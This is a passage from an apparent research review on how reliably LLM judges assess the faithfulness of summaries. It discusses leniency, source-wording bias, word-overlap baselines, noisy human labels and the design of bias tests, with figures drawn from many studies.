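On a rating scale, LLM judges often have the opposite problem and give almost everything full marks. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared ways of prompting models to summarize, and had both people and a GPT-based G-Eval judge rate the results from 1 to 5. For faithfulness, G-Eval gave all five systems in the comparison between 4.96 and 4.99, while people using the same criteria gave them between 3.98 and 4.42.

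A lenient judge that adds half a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Leniency does more harm when scores cluster near the maximum, because the differences between systems become so small that chance can decide their order. Human raters scored GPT-5's summaries higher (4.42) than those from a method called Extract-to-Abstract (3.98), in which GPT-4.1 picks out important sentences and then uses them to help write a summary. G-Eval reversed the order, giving GPT-5 4.96 and Extract-to-Abstract 4.99. If every G-Eval rating was a 4 or a 5, then four in 100 of GPT-5's summaries got a 4, compared with one in 100 for Extract-to-Abstract, so the ranking depended on a difference of three summaries in 100.

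This result does not establish a preference for source wording. Extract-to-Abstract starts from extracted sentences, but Yuan and Zhang found that the reasoning models, including GPT-5, also wrote relatively extractive summaries, and a gap of 0.03 is too small to interpret. The gap in human faithfulness ratings may partly reflect completeness. People rated Extract-to-Abstract far lower than GPT-5 for completeness (2.77 against 4.48), and annoyance at missing content could have affected their faithfulness ratings.

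A ceiling can also hide source-wording bias. If a judge gives both a close copy and a free paraphrase 5 out of 5, the scores show no bias, even if the judge would choose the copy every time in a pairwise comparison. A study that finds no bias on a five-point scale should therefore report how many summaries scored 5.

### Hotel highlights and word overlap

A judge's correlation with human ratings is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) included several baselines in *Real-World Summarization*, a study of hotel highlights, which are short selling points that an LLM writes from a hotel's description and reviews. For each of 120 highlights, about 20 people had recorded whether they saw an error, and the researchers compared automatic scores with the share who did.

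| Method | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap with the description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L, recall version | 0.56 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Word overlap did nearly as well as the best method, presumably because invented details tend to introduce new words. Schmidtová and colleagues point out that word overlap easily fails on negation. Yet a judge that only rewarded source wording would have done fairly well in this test, so agreement with people is not enough to show that a judge checks meaning.

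The LLM judges had a different task, so the study doesn't show that word overlap beats them. They had to mark the exact wrong words in a larger set of 496 highlights, which two groups of crowdworkers had also marked. The two groups found 320 and 315 errors. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate. The models marked more errors when the researchers told them to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct highlight.

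The human annotations were also poor. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, and experts at the hotel-search company trivago reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The true number of errors was therefore probably well below 320, which would make GPT-4o's count of 556 even less accurate.

### Finding the errors

A judge can be right to reject a summary but do so for the wrong reason, for example by flagging a faithful sentence and missing the unfaithful one. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues built a benchmark called FINAL to test for this (*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, 2025). It has 1,405 summaries, each with a list of its errors described in plain words. The judge writes its own list of errors, and GPT-4o matches the errors in the two lists. When people checked GPT-4o's matching, it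 had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92.

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the judge reports. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With an instruction to reason first, the four judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
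| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Even the best judge missed a third of the errors, and a third of the errors it reported were not real. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

Reasoning before answering made a large difference here, unlike in the tests by Sheth and colleagues, where the judge only had to give a verdict. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall fell to 0.26, though its precision rose to 0.78. The judges also caught more unfaithful summaries when they had to list the errors than when they had to answer yes or no, even though the latter seems easier. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to find every error makes the models read more thoroughly.

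The errors that the judges missed were most often true statements that weren't in the source. In the researchers' example, the source mentions a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. To test whether the model's own knowledge was the cause, they replaced such details with similar but false ones. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false details, so it had been accepting the original ones as faithful because they were true.

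Most false alarms occurred because the judges failed to make a simple deduction from the source, or complained that the summary had left something out, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary said. In a smaller group, which Peisakhovsky and colleagues call "overly literal", the judges reported superficial changes in wording as errors. These cases show that LLM judges sometimes reject a faithful rewording, but not how often they would have accepted one closer to the source.

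### Recent benchmark results

FaithBench is still the hardest of the well-known benchmarks for summaries, partly because Bao and colleagues chose its 75 articles from those whose summaries had divided automatic detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares FaithBench with three other collections, using several judges and prompts. The table gives the best result on each collection for a judge prompted without annotated examples, along with the later result for GPT-6 Sol.

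| Collection | Best prompted judge | Balanced accuracy | Year of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, newer systems only | o3-mini (high reasoning) | 82.6% | 2025 |
| RAGTruth, summaries only | GPT-4o | 85.1% | 2025 |
| TofuEval, council meetings | Qwen2.5 72B | 83.4% | 2025 |
| FaithBench | o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8% | 2025 |
| RAGTruth, all three tasks | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 2026 |

GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-4o on RAGTruth, but it may not be a worse judge, because it had a different prompt and a different mixture of texts, and the figures for 2025 are the best of several attempts. The prompt alone can change a score a great deal. Qwen2.5 72B got its 83.4% with a reason-first prompt that Luo and colleagues published in 2023, but only 68.8% on the same summaries with a prompt from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark.

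Averages over many datasets can also hide disagreement between checkers. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, re-tested five leading factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found that the metrics were inconsistent with each other and often misestimated how accurate a system's output was.

Tamber and colleagues improved the FaithBench result considerably with a method called FaithJudge. Before the judge rates a summary, it receives the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. With these examples, o3-mini reached 84.0%, rejecting 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and passing 176 of 203 faithful ones. The method needs annotated summaries of the same article, so it suits a leaderboard that reuses its articles but can't help with a new document. The score excludes 151 summaries that annotators called benign or questionable, which are the cases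 where a judge's standard for acceptable rewording would matter most.

### How reliable are the human labels?

All these figures are based on the assumption that the human labels are correct, but Zhang and colleagues found that "faithful" can mean "mostly faithful". They call this averaging bias.

Errors by the LLM judges could also explain Zhang and colleagues' evidence. One wrong sentence verdict can completely change the lowest verdict in a summary but moves the average only a little, so an error-prone judge would make the human labels look like averages even if they weren't. To check this, the researchers had an annotator label 492 sentences without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and the collection. By the researchers' calculations, that was too little to account for the pattern.

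They then looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had rejected at least one sentence, and checked some of the rejected sentences by hand.

| Collection | Share of "faithful" summaries that all five judges faulted | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
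| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The samples are small, but if the confirmed share holds for the rest, roughly three in ten of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-Other contain an error. A perfect judge would reject them all, and each rejection would count as a false alarm. Even if every "unfaithful" label were right, the perfect judge's balanced accuracy would be about 84%. A more lenient judge could score higher by passing summaries that are mostly faithful.

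HaluEval is weaker evidence of how closely the judges match human annotators, because its "faithful" label may only show where a summary came from, not what a careful reader concluded. Its unfaithful summaries came from ChatGPT, and its faithful ones are reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. Some of those reference summaries contain leftover website text, and the judges reasonably rejected them.

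When validating a judge, collecting a human label for every sentence and applying the strict rule afterwards helps, but may not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis within sentences, using TofuEval and MSumBench, the human sentence labels again followed the average of the smaller claims more closely than the lowest.

Other datasets have the same kind of missed error. FINAL started from an older collection called DeFacto. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues used an LLM to help recheck 500 DeFacto summaries labelled "consistent", they found errors in 128. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers reviewed cases where the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. On news summaries from SummEval, the two models agreed against the label in 63 of the 100 cases reviewed, and the reviewers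 sided with the models in 55 of those. On QAGS-C, a smaller collection, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

That rise probably overstates the improvement. The reviewers saw each model's verdict and its reasons before deciding, and the MSumBench study had found that annotators tend to repeat the mistakes of an LLM whose verdict they can see. Atasoy and colleagues also kept the original label wherever both models agreed with it, so any mistake shared by the label and both models still counts as a correct answer. A fairer review would hide the models' verdicts and include some of the undisputed cases.

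Specialists' labels aren't necessarily a more reliable standard. In one dataset that Zhong and Litman used, two attorneys labelled summaries of US bills and two doctors labelled summaries of medical papers. Cohen's kappa was only 0.17 for the attorneys and 0.11 for the doctors. Kappa can be low when errors are rare, even if two people agree on most cases. But these pairs agreed so little about which summaries were wrong that an LLM judge could closely match one expert and still agree poorly with the other.

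## Is copied wording a fair sign of faithfulness?

A judge that gives higher scores to summaries worded like the source may be right. Copying a whole sentence avoids the errors in names and numbers that rewriting it can introduce. If summaries that stay close to the source's wording are more faithful on average, a correlation between coverage and scores does not prove bias. Most of the evidence on this comes from 2020 to 2022, before LLM judges, when researchers worked with small models trained specifically to write summaries or detect errors in them.

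### Copying and error rates

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) compared summarizers trained on two news collections. In CNN/DM, from CNN and the Daily Mail, the reference summaries are bullet-point highlights, and models trained on them mostly copy or shorten source sentences. In XSum, the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues studied, each reference is a single freely worded sentence, and the models learn to rephrase. Crowdworkers judged sentences from several systems, two of which the researchers had trained on both collections. The faithfulness score is the average share of crowdworkers who called a sentence faithful.

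| System and training data | Three-word phrases not in the source | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, CNN/DM | 13% | 70% |
| Pointer-generator, XSum | 97% | 40% |
| BertSum, CNN/DM | 39% | 95% |
| BertSum, XSum | 98% | 61% |

Both systems were much less faithful on XSum, but the collections differ in more than wording. Most XSum references contain details that are not in the article, so a model trained on them also learns to add such details.

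On CNN/DM, BertSum reworded more than the pointer-generator and was still far more faithful. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because Durmus, He and Diab left out any sentence that copied a source sentence, or an unbroken piece of one, exactly. They considered such sentences very likely faithful. These made up 70% of the pointer-generator's output and 14% of BertSum's. If all of them were faithful, the overall scores would be about 91% for the pointer-generator and 96% for BertSum, so copying brought the weaker model close to the stronger one.

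Copying shorter pieces is riskier. One source in the study reports that the world's oldest person has died and that she was born on March 5, 1898. A system joined two fragments to produce the false sentence "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." Every word comes from the source, so coverage is 1.00. Density is (6² + 4²)/10 = 5.2.

Among the sentences that remained after the exclusions, word overlap with the source correlated only weakly with human faithfulness scores on CNN/DM (Pearson 0.12 to 0.13) and not significantly on XSum. FEQA, the question-answering metric that the paper introduced, reached 0.32 on CNN/DM and 0.26 on XSum. Word overlap was therefore a poor guide to the faithfulness of these sentences, for which a judge would most need one.

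A better experiment varies the copying while keeping the model and the articles the same. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, did this by penalizing or rewarding copied fragments as the model wrote. At one setting of the penalty, a copied run of four words halves a summary's probability, and a run of eight words cuts it to a sixteenth. They measured rewording on a scale from 0% to 100% and had annotators check one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. For the model trained on CNN/DM, the results were:

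| Rewording | Sentences judged faithful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94.8% |
| 18% (no penalty or reward) | 91.2% |
| 44% | 87.0% |
| 71% | 76.7% |

This is the best evidence that copying protects against errors, although the penalty may exaggerate the effect by forcing the model to produce phrasing it normally wouldn't. The size of the effect also varies. Dreyer and colleagues used the trend for each model to estimate faithfulness at 50% rewording, which was 84.4% for the CNN/DM model and 56.7% for the XSum model. That gap of 28 points is larger than the whole drop in the table.

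There is less evidence from LLMs. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to choose a word if it would complete a pair of words found in the source. People compared 50 summaries with and without this change, and judged the version with more copying more faithful in 9 cases, less faithful in 4, and tied in 37. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

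### Comparing systems at equal coverage

If copying improves faithfulness, a developer can raise a system's faithfulness score without improving its paraphrasing. Ladhak and colleagues suspected that some published improvements came from more copying. They tested summarizers trained on Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence. Models with higher average coverage, the share of a summary's words that come from the source, also scored higher on all three automatic faithfulness metrics in the study.

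They therefore proposed comparing each system with a control that copies equally often. To build the controls, they sorted the training examples by the coverage of their reference summaries and divided them into four groups. They trained a separate copy of BART on each group, with no special measures to improve faithfulness. Annotators then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

| Control model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
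|---|---|---|
| Q1 (least extractive training data) | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Q2 | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Q3 | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Q4 (most extractive training data) | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Plotting these four points and joining them gives a trade-off curve, which estimates how faithful a system would be if it did nothing but copy more or less. If $F$ is a system's faithfulness, $c$ its coverage and $T(c)$ the height of the curve at that coverage, then

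$$\text{effective faithfulness} = F - T(c)$$

A positive result means the system is more faithful than its amount of copying would predict. The table below shows the results for four other systems, using linear interpolation between the control points.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
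| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, and the DAE method trains only on words that an error detector marks as correct. Both beat ordinary BART by three or four points, but neither scored above the curve for its level of copying, so extra copying could explain their gains. The selector looks at the four controls' summaries and chooses the most reworded one that an error detector marks as correct. With only 200 articles, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

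A further experiment shows that copying isn't necessary for faithfulness. Ladhak and colleagues used the human labels to pick the best of the four summaries for each article, preferring more rewording among the faithful ones. Faithfulness reached 98%, with coverage of only 63.6%. This is a best case, since they used the same labels to choose the summaries and to score them. But it means that at least one model had usually written a faithful summary, often a fairly freely worded one.

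The curve corrects comparisons between systems, but it can't show whether a judge is biased. If a judge replaced the annotators and added points for coverage alone, it would raise the scores of a system and its control equally, and the bias would cancel out. The method also needs training data with a wide range of coverage, and it matches systems on average rather than summary by summary.

### When relying on wording is reasonable

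These figures support a better defence of a judge that rewards close wording. Suppose the judge detects half of all unfaithful summaries, and it finds nothing wrong with one summary from Q4 and one from Q1. If we treat the scores above as shares of faithful summaries, the chance that the Q4 summary is faithful is now 0.89/(0.89 + 0.055), or 94%. For the Q1 summary it is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.14), or 84%. A judge whose scores reflect its confidence should therefore score the Q4 summary higher, even if both happen to be faithful.

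A judge that treats copied wording as a sign of faithfulness has source-wording bias by definition, but the bias makes its scores more accurate on average if two conditions hold. First, the judge must be unable to check the summary properly, because a judge that detected every error would not need wording as a clue. Second, copying must be as good a clue in the summaries being judged as it was in the ones the judge learned from.

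### Density and trained metrics

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, showed what can happen when the second condition fails. They tested FactCC and DAE, two small models trained to detect unfaithful text, on human-rated CNN/DM summaries from 16 systems. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did.

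The two metrics also correlated more strongly with density than with human ratings. FactCC's correlation was 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density, and DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. A metric that reproduced the human ratings exactly would correlate with density only as much as the ratings do, which was roughly 0.38. DAE's correlation with density was twice that. Errors in the human ratings could explain some of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

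Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto call density a spurious correlate, meaning an attribute that correlates with human judgement in the evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. They give the example of a chatbot test in which every reply is either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do extremely well on this test without checking whether any reply answered the question. Density likewise works when the systems that copy more are also more faithful, but it can't separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one with the same amount of copying.

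To see whether this mattered in practice, the researchers measured how often each metric picked the more faithful of two systems, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then repeated the test on only those systems that reworded a fair amount and scored above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness.

| Metric | All systems | Abstractive and faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
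| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Adversarially trained metric | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Some decline was inevitable, because systems with similar ratings are harder to rank. But the first four metrics all did worse than guessing, which suggests that among the better systems, the more faithful ones tended to copy less. The group comes from only 16 systems, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

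The researchers developed the metric in the last row by training a model to detect unfaithful summaries, while a second component was trained to predict density from the model's internal representation of the text. Whenever the second component succeeded, training adjusted the representation to make density harder to predict. The resulting metric's correlation with density was only 0.28, and it ranked both sets of systems better than FactCC or DAE did. A metric therefore doesn't have to rely on density, and doing so had made FactCC and DAE less accurate.

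*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) similarly reports that every metric tested, including prompt-based ones, did best on summaries whose human labels were predictable from shallow features such as word overlap. Word overlap also nearly matched the best metric on the hotel highlights that Schmidtová and colleagues studied. However, the figures for FactCC and DAE do not transfer directly to LLM judges. FactCC's training set used unaltered source sentences as the examples of faithful text, which is an obvious reason for it to reward copying, and a prompted LLM has had no such training.

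### Misleading extracts

Whole copied sentences can also mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries that 16 systems produced from 100 CNN/DM articles. These systems only select text from the source and keep it in order. Four annotators with training in language processing or computer science checked the summaries for five kinds of problem and found at least one in 30.3% of them.

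| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or phrase refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | The source says that climbers leave trash on Everest, and "that's why" an army team will collect it. The summary omits the trash, so the reason appears to be that most climbers fail to reach the top. |
| A pronoun or phrase has no clear referent | 15.4% | A summary about a regulator's penalty against the energy company PG&E mentions "its website" without making clear whose. |
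| Two pieces of text connect wrongly | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs into "to clean up the trash", but they died trying to climb Everest. |
| A piece of text lacks context that it needs | 10.7% | A summary calls five sisters "the first all-female quintuplets" and omits "born in the U.S." |
| The selection misleads in another way | 4.9% | A summary about a steak-eating contest describes the teams of football players and wrestlers, but not the woman who beat them. |

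The 30.3% figure overstates how often extracts are unfaithful in the strict sense. Zhang, Wan and Bansal counted only wrong references and wrong connections as unsupported by the source, and these affected at most 5.1% of the summaries. They classed the other problems as ambiguity or bias, but the line between these categories is not always clear. The quintuplets article attributes the claim to be first to early news reports, then corrects it in the next sentence with an earlier case from 1959. The extract omits both the attribution and the correction, so it asserts something that the source contradicts.

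Even so, copying whole sentences was fairly safe. Earlier studies had found errors in about 30% and 42% of abstractive summaries from the same collection. The safest extractive system took the article's first three sentences, which usually make sense together. The worst system joined fragments chosen to match the reference summary, and averaged about one kind of problem per summary.

Existing metrics missed nearly all of these problems. FactCC's average score was at least 0.90 out of 1 for 15 of the 16 systems. DAE's average error score was 0.02 or less for every system, and rounded to 0.00 for the worst one. The correlation with the number of kinds of problem annotators found was 0.05 for DAE, 0.11 for FactCC, 0.17 for the question-answering metric QuestEval and 0.37 for BERTScore.

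FactCC and DAE miss these problems, which arise between sentences, because they check only single sentences or links between words within a sentence. LLM judges given one sentence at a time have the same limitation. The researchers built a new metric, ExtEval, that looks for dangling pronouns, connecting words without their context, and shifts in sentiment. Its correlation with faithfulness ratings was 0.54 on the summaries they had designed it around, but about 0.1 on four extractive systems from another collection.

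LLM judges have a similar weakness with missing text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a planted error. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the notes apart when content had been added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it had been deleted (0.5 is chance). A judge asked only about faithfulness is arguably right to ignore a deletion, but it will also pass an extract like the one about the steak contest.

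### Human and model summaries

Copying may have become a less reliable sign of faithfulness as summarizers have improved. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that human writers used more new wording than every LLM tested, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, in one-sentence summaries of scientific abstracts. A judge that rewarded closeness to the source's wording would therefore tend to favour the LLM summaries over the human ones.

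Yet in the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, human raters and a panel of LLM judges that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both rated the human summaries as more faithful than the models'. The human summaries had a more varied vocabulary and followed the order of the source less closely. This suggests that any preference these judges had for source wording was too weak to outweigh the other differences between the summaries. It isn't a direct reversal of the older pattern, because Liu and colleagues did not measure copying.

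### What a test of bias must hold fixed

A test of source-wording bias has to compare summaries that make the same claims about the same source. Rewording one faithful summary without changing its facts is a safer way to get such pairs than choosing summaries that annotators have labelled "faithful". That label can mean "mostly faithful", and the hidden errors may be more common in the summary that copies less from the source. Annotators also find rewording harder to judge. In the study by Durmus, He and Diab, an average of 95% of annotators agreed on BertSum's CNN/DM sentences, but only 70% on its XSum sentences.

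The two versions should also include the same details, since a judge might reward the copied one for being more complete. They should be about the same length, because length affects density and judges may prefer a certain length. If a person wrote one version and an LLM the other, self-preference could produce the same result as source-wording bias. The copied version must read naturally, with no pronouns that refer to nothing in the summary, or the judge may mark it down for clumsiness, which would offset the bias in the average score.

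Pairs of equally faithful summaries can show that a judge prefers source wording, but not whether the preference is strong enough to make it accept errors. Testing that also requires summaries that follow the source's wording closely but contain an error, such as the one that gives the oldest person's date of birth as her date of death, and freely worded summaries with the same error. A factorial test, which combines both kinds of wording with both faithful and unfaithful content, can then measure the effects of wording and faithfulness separately.

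## Do LLM judges score a summary higher for sounding like its source?

The claim that LLM judges favour source wording dates from the first months of ChatGPT. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, concluded that the model tended to rate a summary as consistent when it shared many words with its source, whether or not the source supported it. Their judge was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. They inferred the bias from patterns in the model's mistakes and did not vary the overlap, for example by rewording a summary to see whether the verdict changed, so other explanations remain possible.

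### ChatGPT's verdicts on six collections

Luo and colleagues tested ChatGPT on SummaC, a benchmark that combines six older collections of human-labeled summaries. They asked it whether each summary was consistent with its article, yes or no, and counted answers such as "mostly consistent" as no. When prompted to reason step by step, ChatGPT passed more than 95% of the faithful summaries in five of the six collections, but it also passed many unfaithful ones.

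We can estimate how many unfaithful summaries the judge missed from its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries it passed and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. On CoGenSumm this was 74.3%, so the two shares add up to 148.6%. If the judge passed between 95% and 100% of the faithful summaries, it rejected between 48.6% and 53.6% of the unfaithful ones and missed roughly half. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for the other collections.

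| Collection | Articles from | Share of summaries labelled faithful | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful summaries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DM | 49.8% | 74.3% | 46–51% |
| Polytope | CNN/DM | 6.6% | 61.4% | 72–77% |
| FactCC | CNN/DM | 85.0% | 79.5% | 36–41% |
| SummEval | CNN/DM | 90.6% | 83.3% | 28–33% |
| FRANK | CNN/DM and XSum | 33.2% | 82.6% | 30–35% |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 10.2% | 63.1% | pattern reversed |

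Luo and colleagues pointed out that most CNN/DM summaries nearly copy sentences from the article. An error in such a summary is often a small change to a copied sentence, so a judge that relied on similarity would miss it. On the freely worded summaries in XSumFaith, which Maynez and colleagues collected, ChatGPT more often judged summaries unfaithful, so it did better on unfaithful summaries and worse on faithful ones. A preference for source wording would explain both results.

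Leniency alone would explain only the first result. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which LLM evaluators were far better at identifying faithful statements than unfaithful ones. A judge that tends to rate summaries as faithful will miss errors however the summary is worded. But it should also have rated most XSumFaith summaries as faithful, and ChatGPT became stricter on that dataset.

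A judge's leniency also depends on the scoring procedure. In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20 answers to questions using RAGAS, a metric that checks an answer claim by claim. It found at least one unsupported claim in every answer, including five the author had judged clean. Under the study's own procedure, Haiku seemed too lenient, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more added claims in the same answers. ChatGPT's error rates from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to other judges, or even to the same judge with a different prompt.

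The two kinds of summary also contain different errors. Models trained on XSum learn to add details that the article lacks, and an invented name or date is easier to notice than a missing modifier. A judge with no preference about wording could therefore catch more errors on XSumFaith. This would not explain why the judge also rejected more of the faithful summaries there, but freely worded summaries probably rely more on inference, which a strict judge may reject. Label errors could also matter, since XSumFaith has only about 128 faithful summaries (10.2% of 1,250).

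### Ratings on FRANK

Luo and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate consistency from 1 to 10. On the 2,250 summaries in the original FRANK collection, they compared its ratings with human scores, and did the same for FactCC and DAE. These are the Pearson correlations with the human scores:

| Judge | CNN/DM summaries | XSum summaries | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
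| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| DAE | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Luo and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.50 to 0.34 on the XSum summaries because they share fewer words with their sources. The drop doesn't show that ChatGPT scored these summaries too low, since correlation doesn't depend on the average score. FactCC and DAE had larger drops, which suggests that the XSum summaries were harder to score in general.

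ChatGPT's correlation for the whole collection, 0.70, is higher than for either half. This can happen when the halves have different averages. Suppose people rate the CNN/DM summaries as more faithful on average, and a judge gives every CNN/DM summary an 8 and every XSum summary a 3. Its scores would correlate with the human ones across the whole collection without it checking any facts. Some of the 0.70 could therefore come from ChatGPT giving higher scores to summaries worded like their sources. But a judge that gave the CNN/DM summaries higher scores because they were more faithful would also have a higher correlation across the whole collection. It would be more informative to compare ChatGPT's average score with the human average in each half, at the same level of faithfulness.

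With the rating prompt, ChatGPT also gave 1 out of 10 to a SummEval summary that three experts had given 5 out of 5 for consistency. The summary was a single sentence about the former footballer Paul Merson's unhappiness with a player's call-up to the England squad. ChatGPT marked it down for leaving out the background and Merson's later change of mind, although the prompt had defined 10 as a summary with only supported statements. A judge that deducts points for omissions will tend to favour longer summaries, and if those also copy more, the result will look like a preference for source wording.

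### The missing "half of"

The paper's best-known example is about Radio Rentals, an Australian company. According to the article, people on welfare payments "made up half of Radio Rental's income last year". A summary left out "half of", which changed the meaning to all of the company's income, and ChatGPT called it consistent.

Luo and colleagues then showed ChatGPT the faulty sentence together with a correct one and asked which was more consistent with the article. This time it chose the correct sentence and explained that the other lacked the proportion. The model could evidently detect the error, but had missed it without the correct sentence for comparison.

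The researchers attributed the first verdict to the faulty summary's close wording. The second verdict is no evidence against such a preference, because the correct sentence is even closer to the source. The faulty summary is 17 words long and copies runs of 12 and 5 words, on either side of the gap. The correct one is a single copied run of 14 words. If we ignore capital letters, both have a coverage of 1.00, and their densities are

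$$\frac{12^2 + 5^2}{17} = 9.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{14^2}{14} = 14$$

A judge that simply preferred the denser summary would also have chosen the correct one. ChatGPT's explanation suggests that it compared the meanings, but models can write plausible reasons for choices made on other grounds.

The same problem affects the larger experiment behind this example. In 373 pairs of summary sentences, one faithful and one not, an early 2023 version of ChatGPT chose the faithful sentence 85.2% of the time, compared with 83.9% for human judges in an earlier study. ChatGPT could therefore often tell apart two sentences with very similar wording. But deleting or changing a word in a copied sentence breaks up the copied run, so the faithful sentence may often have been the one with longer copied runs. A harder test would pair a faithful paraphrase with an unfaithful near-copy.

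ChatGPT also rated some freely worded summaries consistent. One, which shares few words with its source article, claimed that Italy's prime minister, Matteo Renzi, had won the latest stage of a vote in parliament. The article reported that the lower house had given final approval to a bill on elections. Luo and colleagues count this rating as a false inference because in Italy both houses have to approve a bill. The rating seems defensible to me because the article text they print calls the lower house's approval final.

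### Literal readings of interviews

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how an LLM judge treats inferences. The researchers divided eight interviews with mathematics teachers into 712 excerpts. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote one sentence per excerpt about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored all 3,560 sentences for faithfulness, correctness and coherence, among other things. Human raters scored 60 of them, with three people rating each.

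Han and colleagues then examined the sentences on which the judge and the people disagreed most. Four of their examples follow, with the texts shortened as in the paper. The human score is the average of three ratings, for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

| Excerpt | Interpretation | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 (faithfulness) |
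| "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | The system's unreliability was frustrating | 4.22 | 2.00 (faithfulness) |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes extensive experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 (faithfulness) |
| "So we're talking about a PD that" | The interviewee discusses professional development | 2.44 | 5.00 (correctness) |

In the first two cases, the judge faulted the interpretation for adding something the speaker had not stated, but people accepted both inferences. In the last two, the judge gave full marks to interpretations that people found thin. Han and colleagues concluded that the judge penalized reasonable inferences and over-rewarded "surface alignment" with the original.

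The scores for whole models fit this reading, although each human average covers only 12 sentences. People rated GPT-5.1 highest for accuracy, at 3.83 out of 5, but the judge ranked it third for faithfulness. Llama 4 Scout tied for the lowest human accuracy score, 3.25, but the judge ranked it second for faithfulness.

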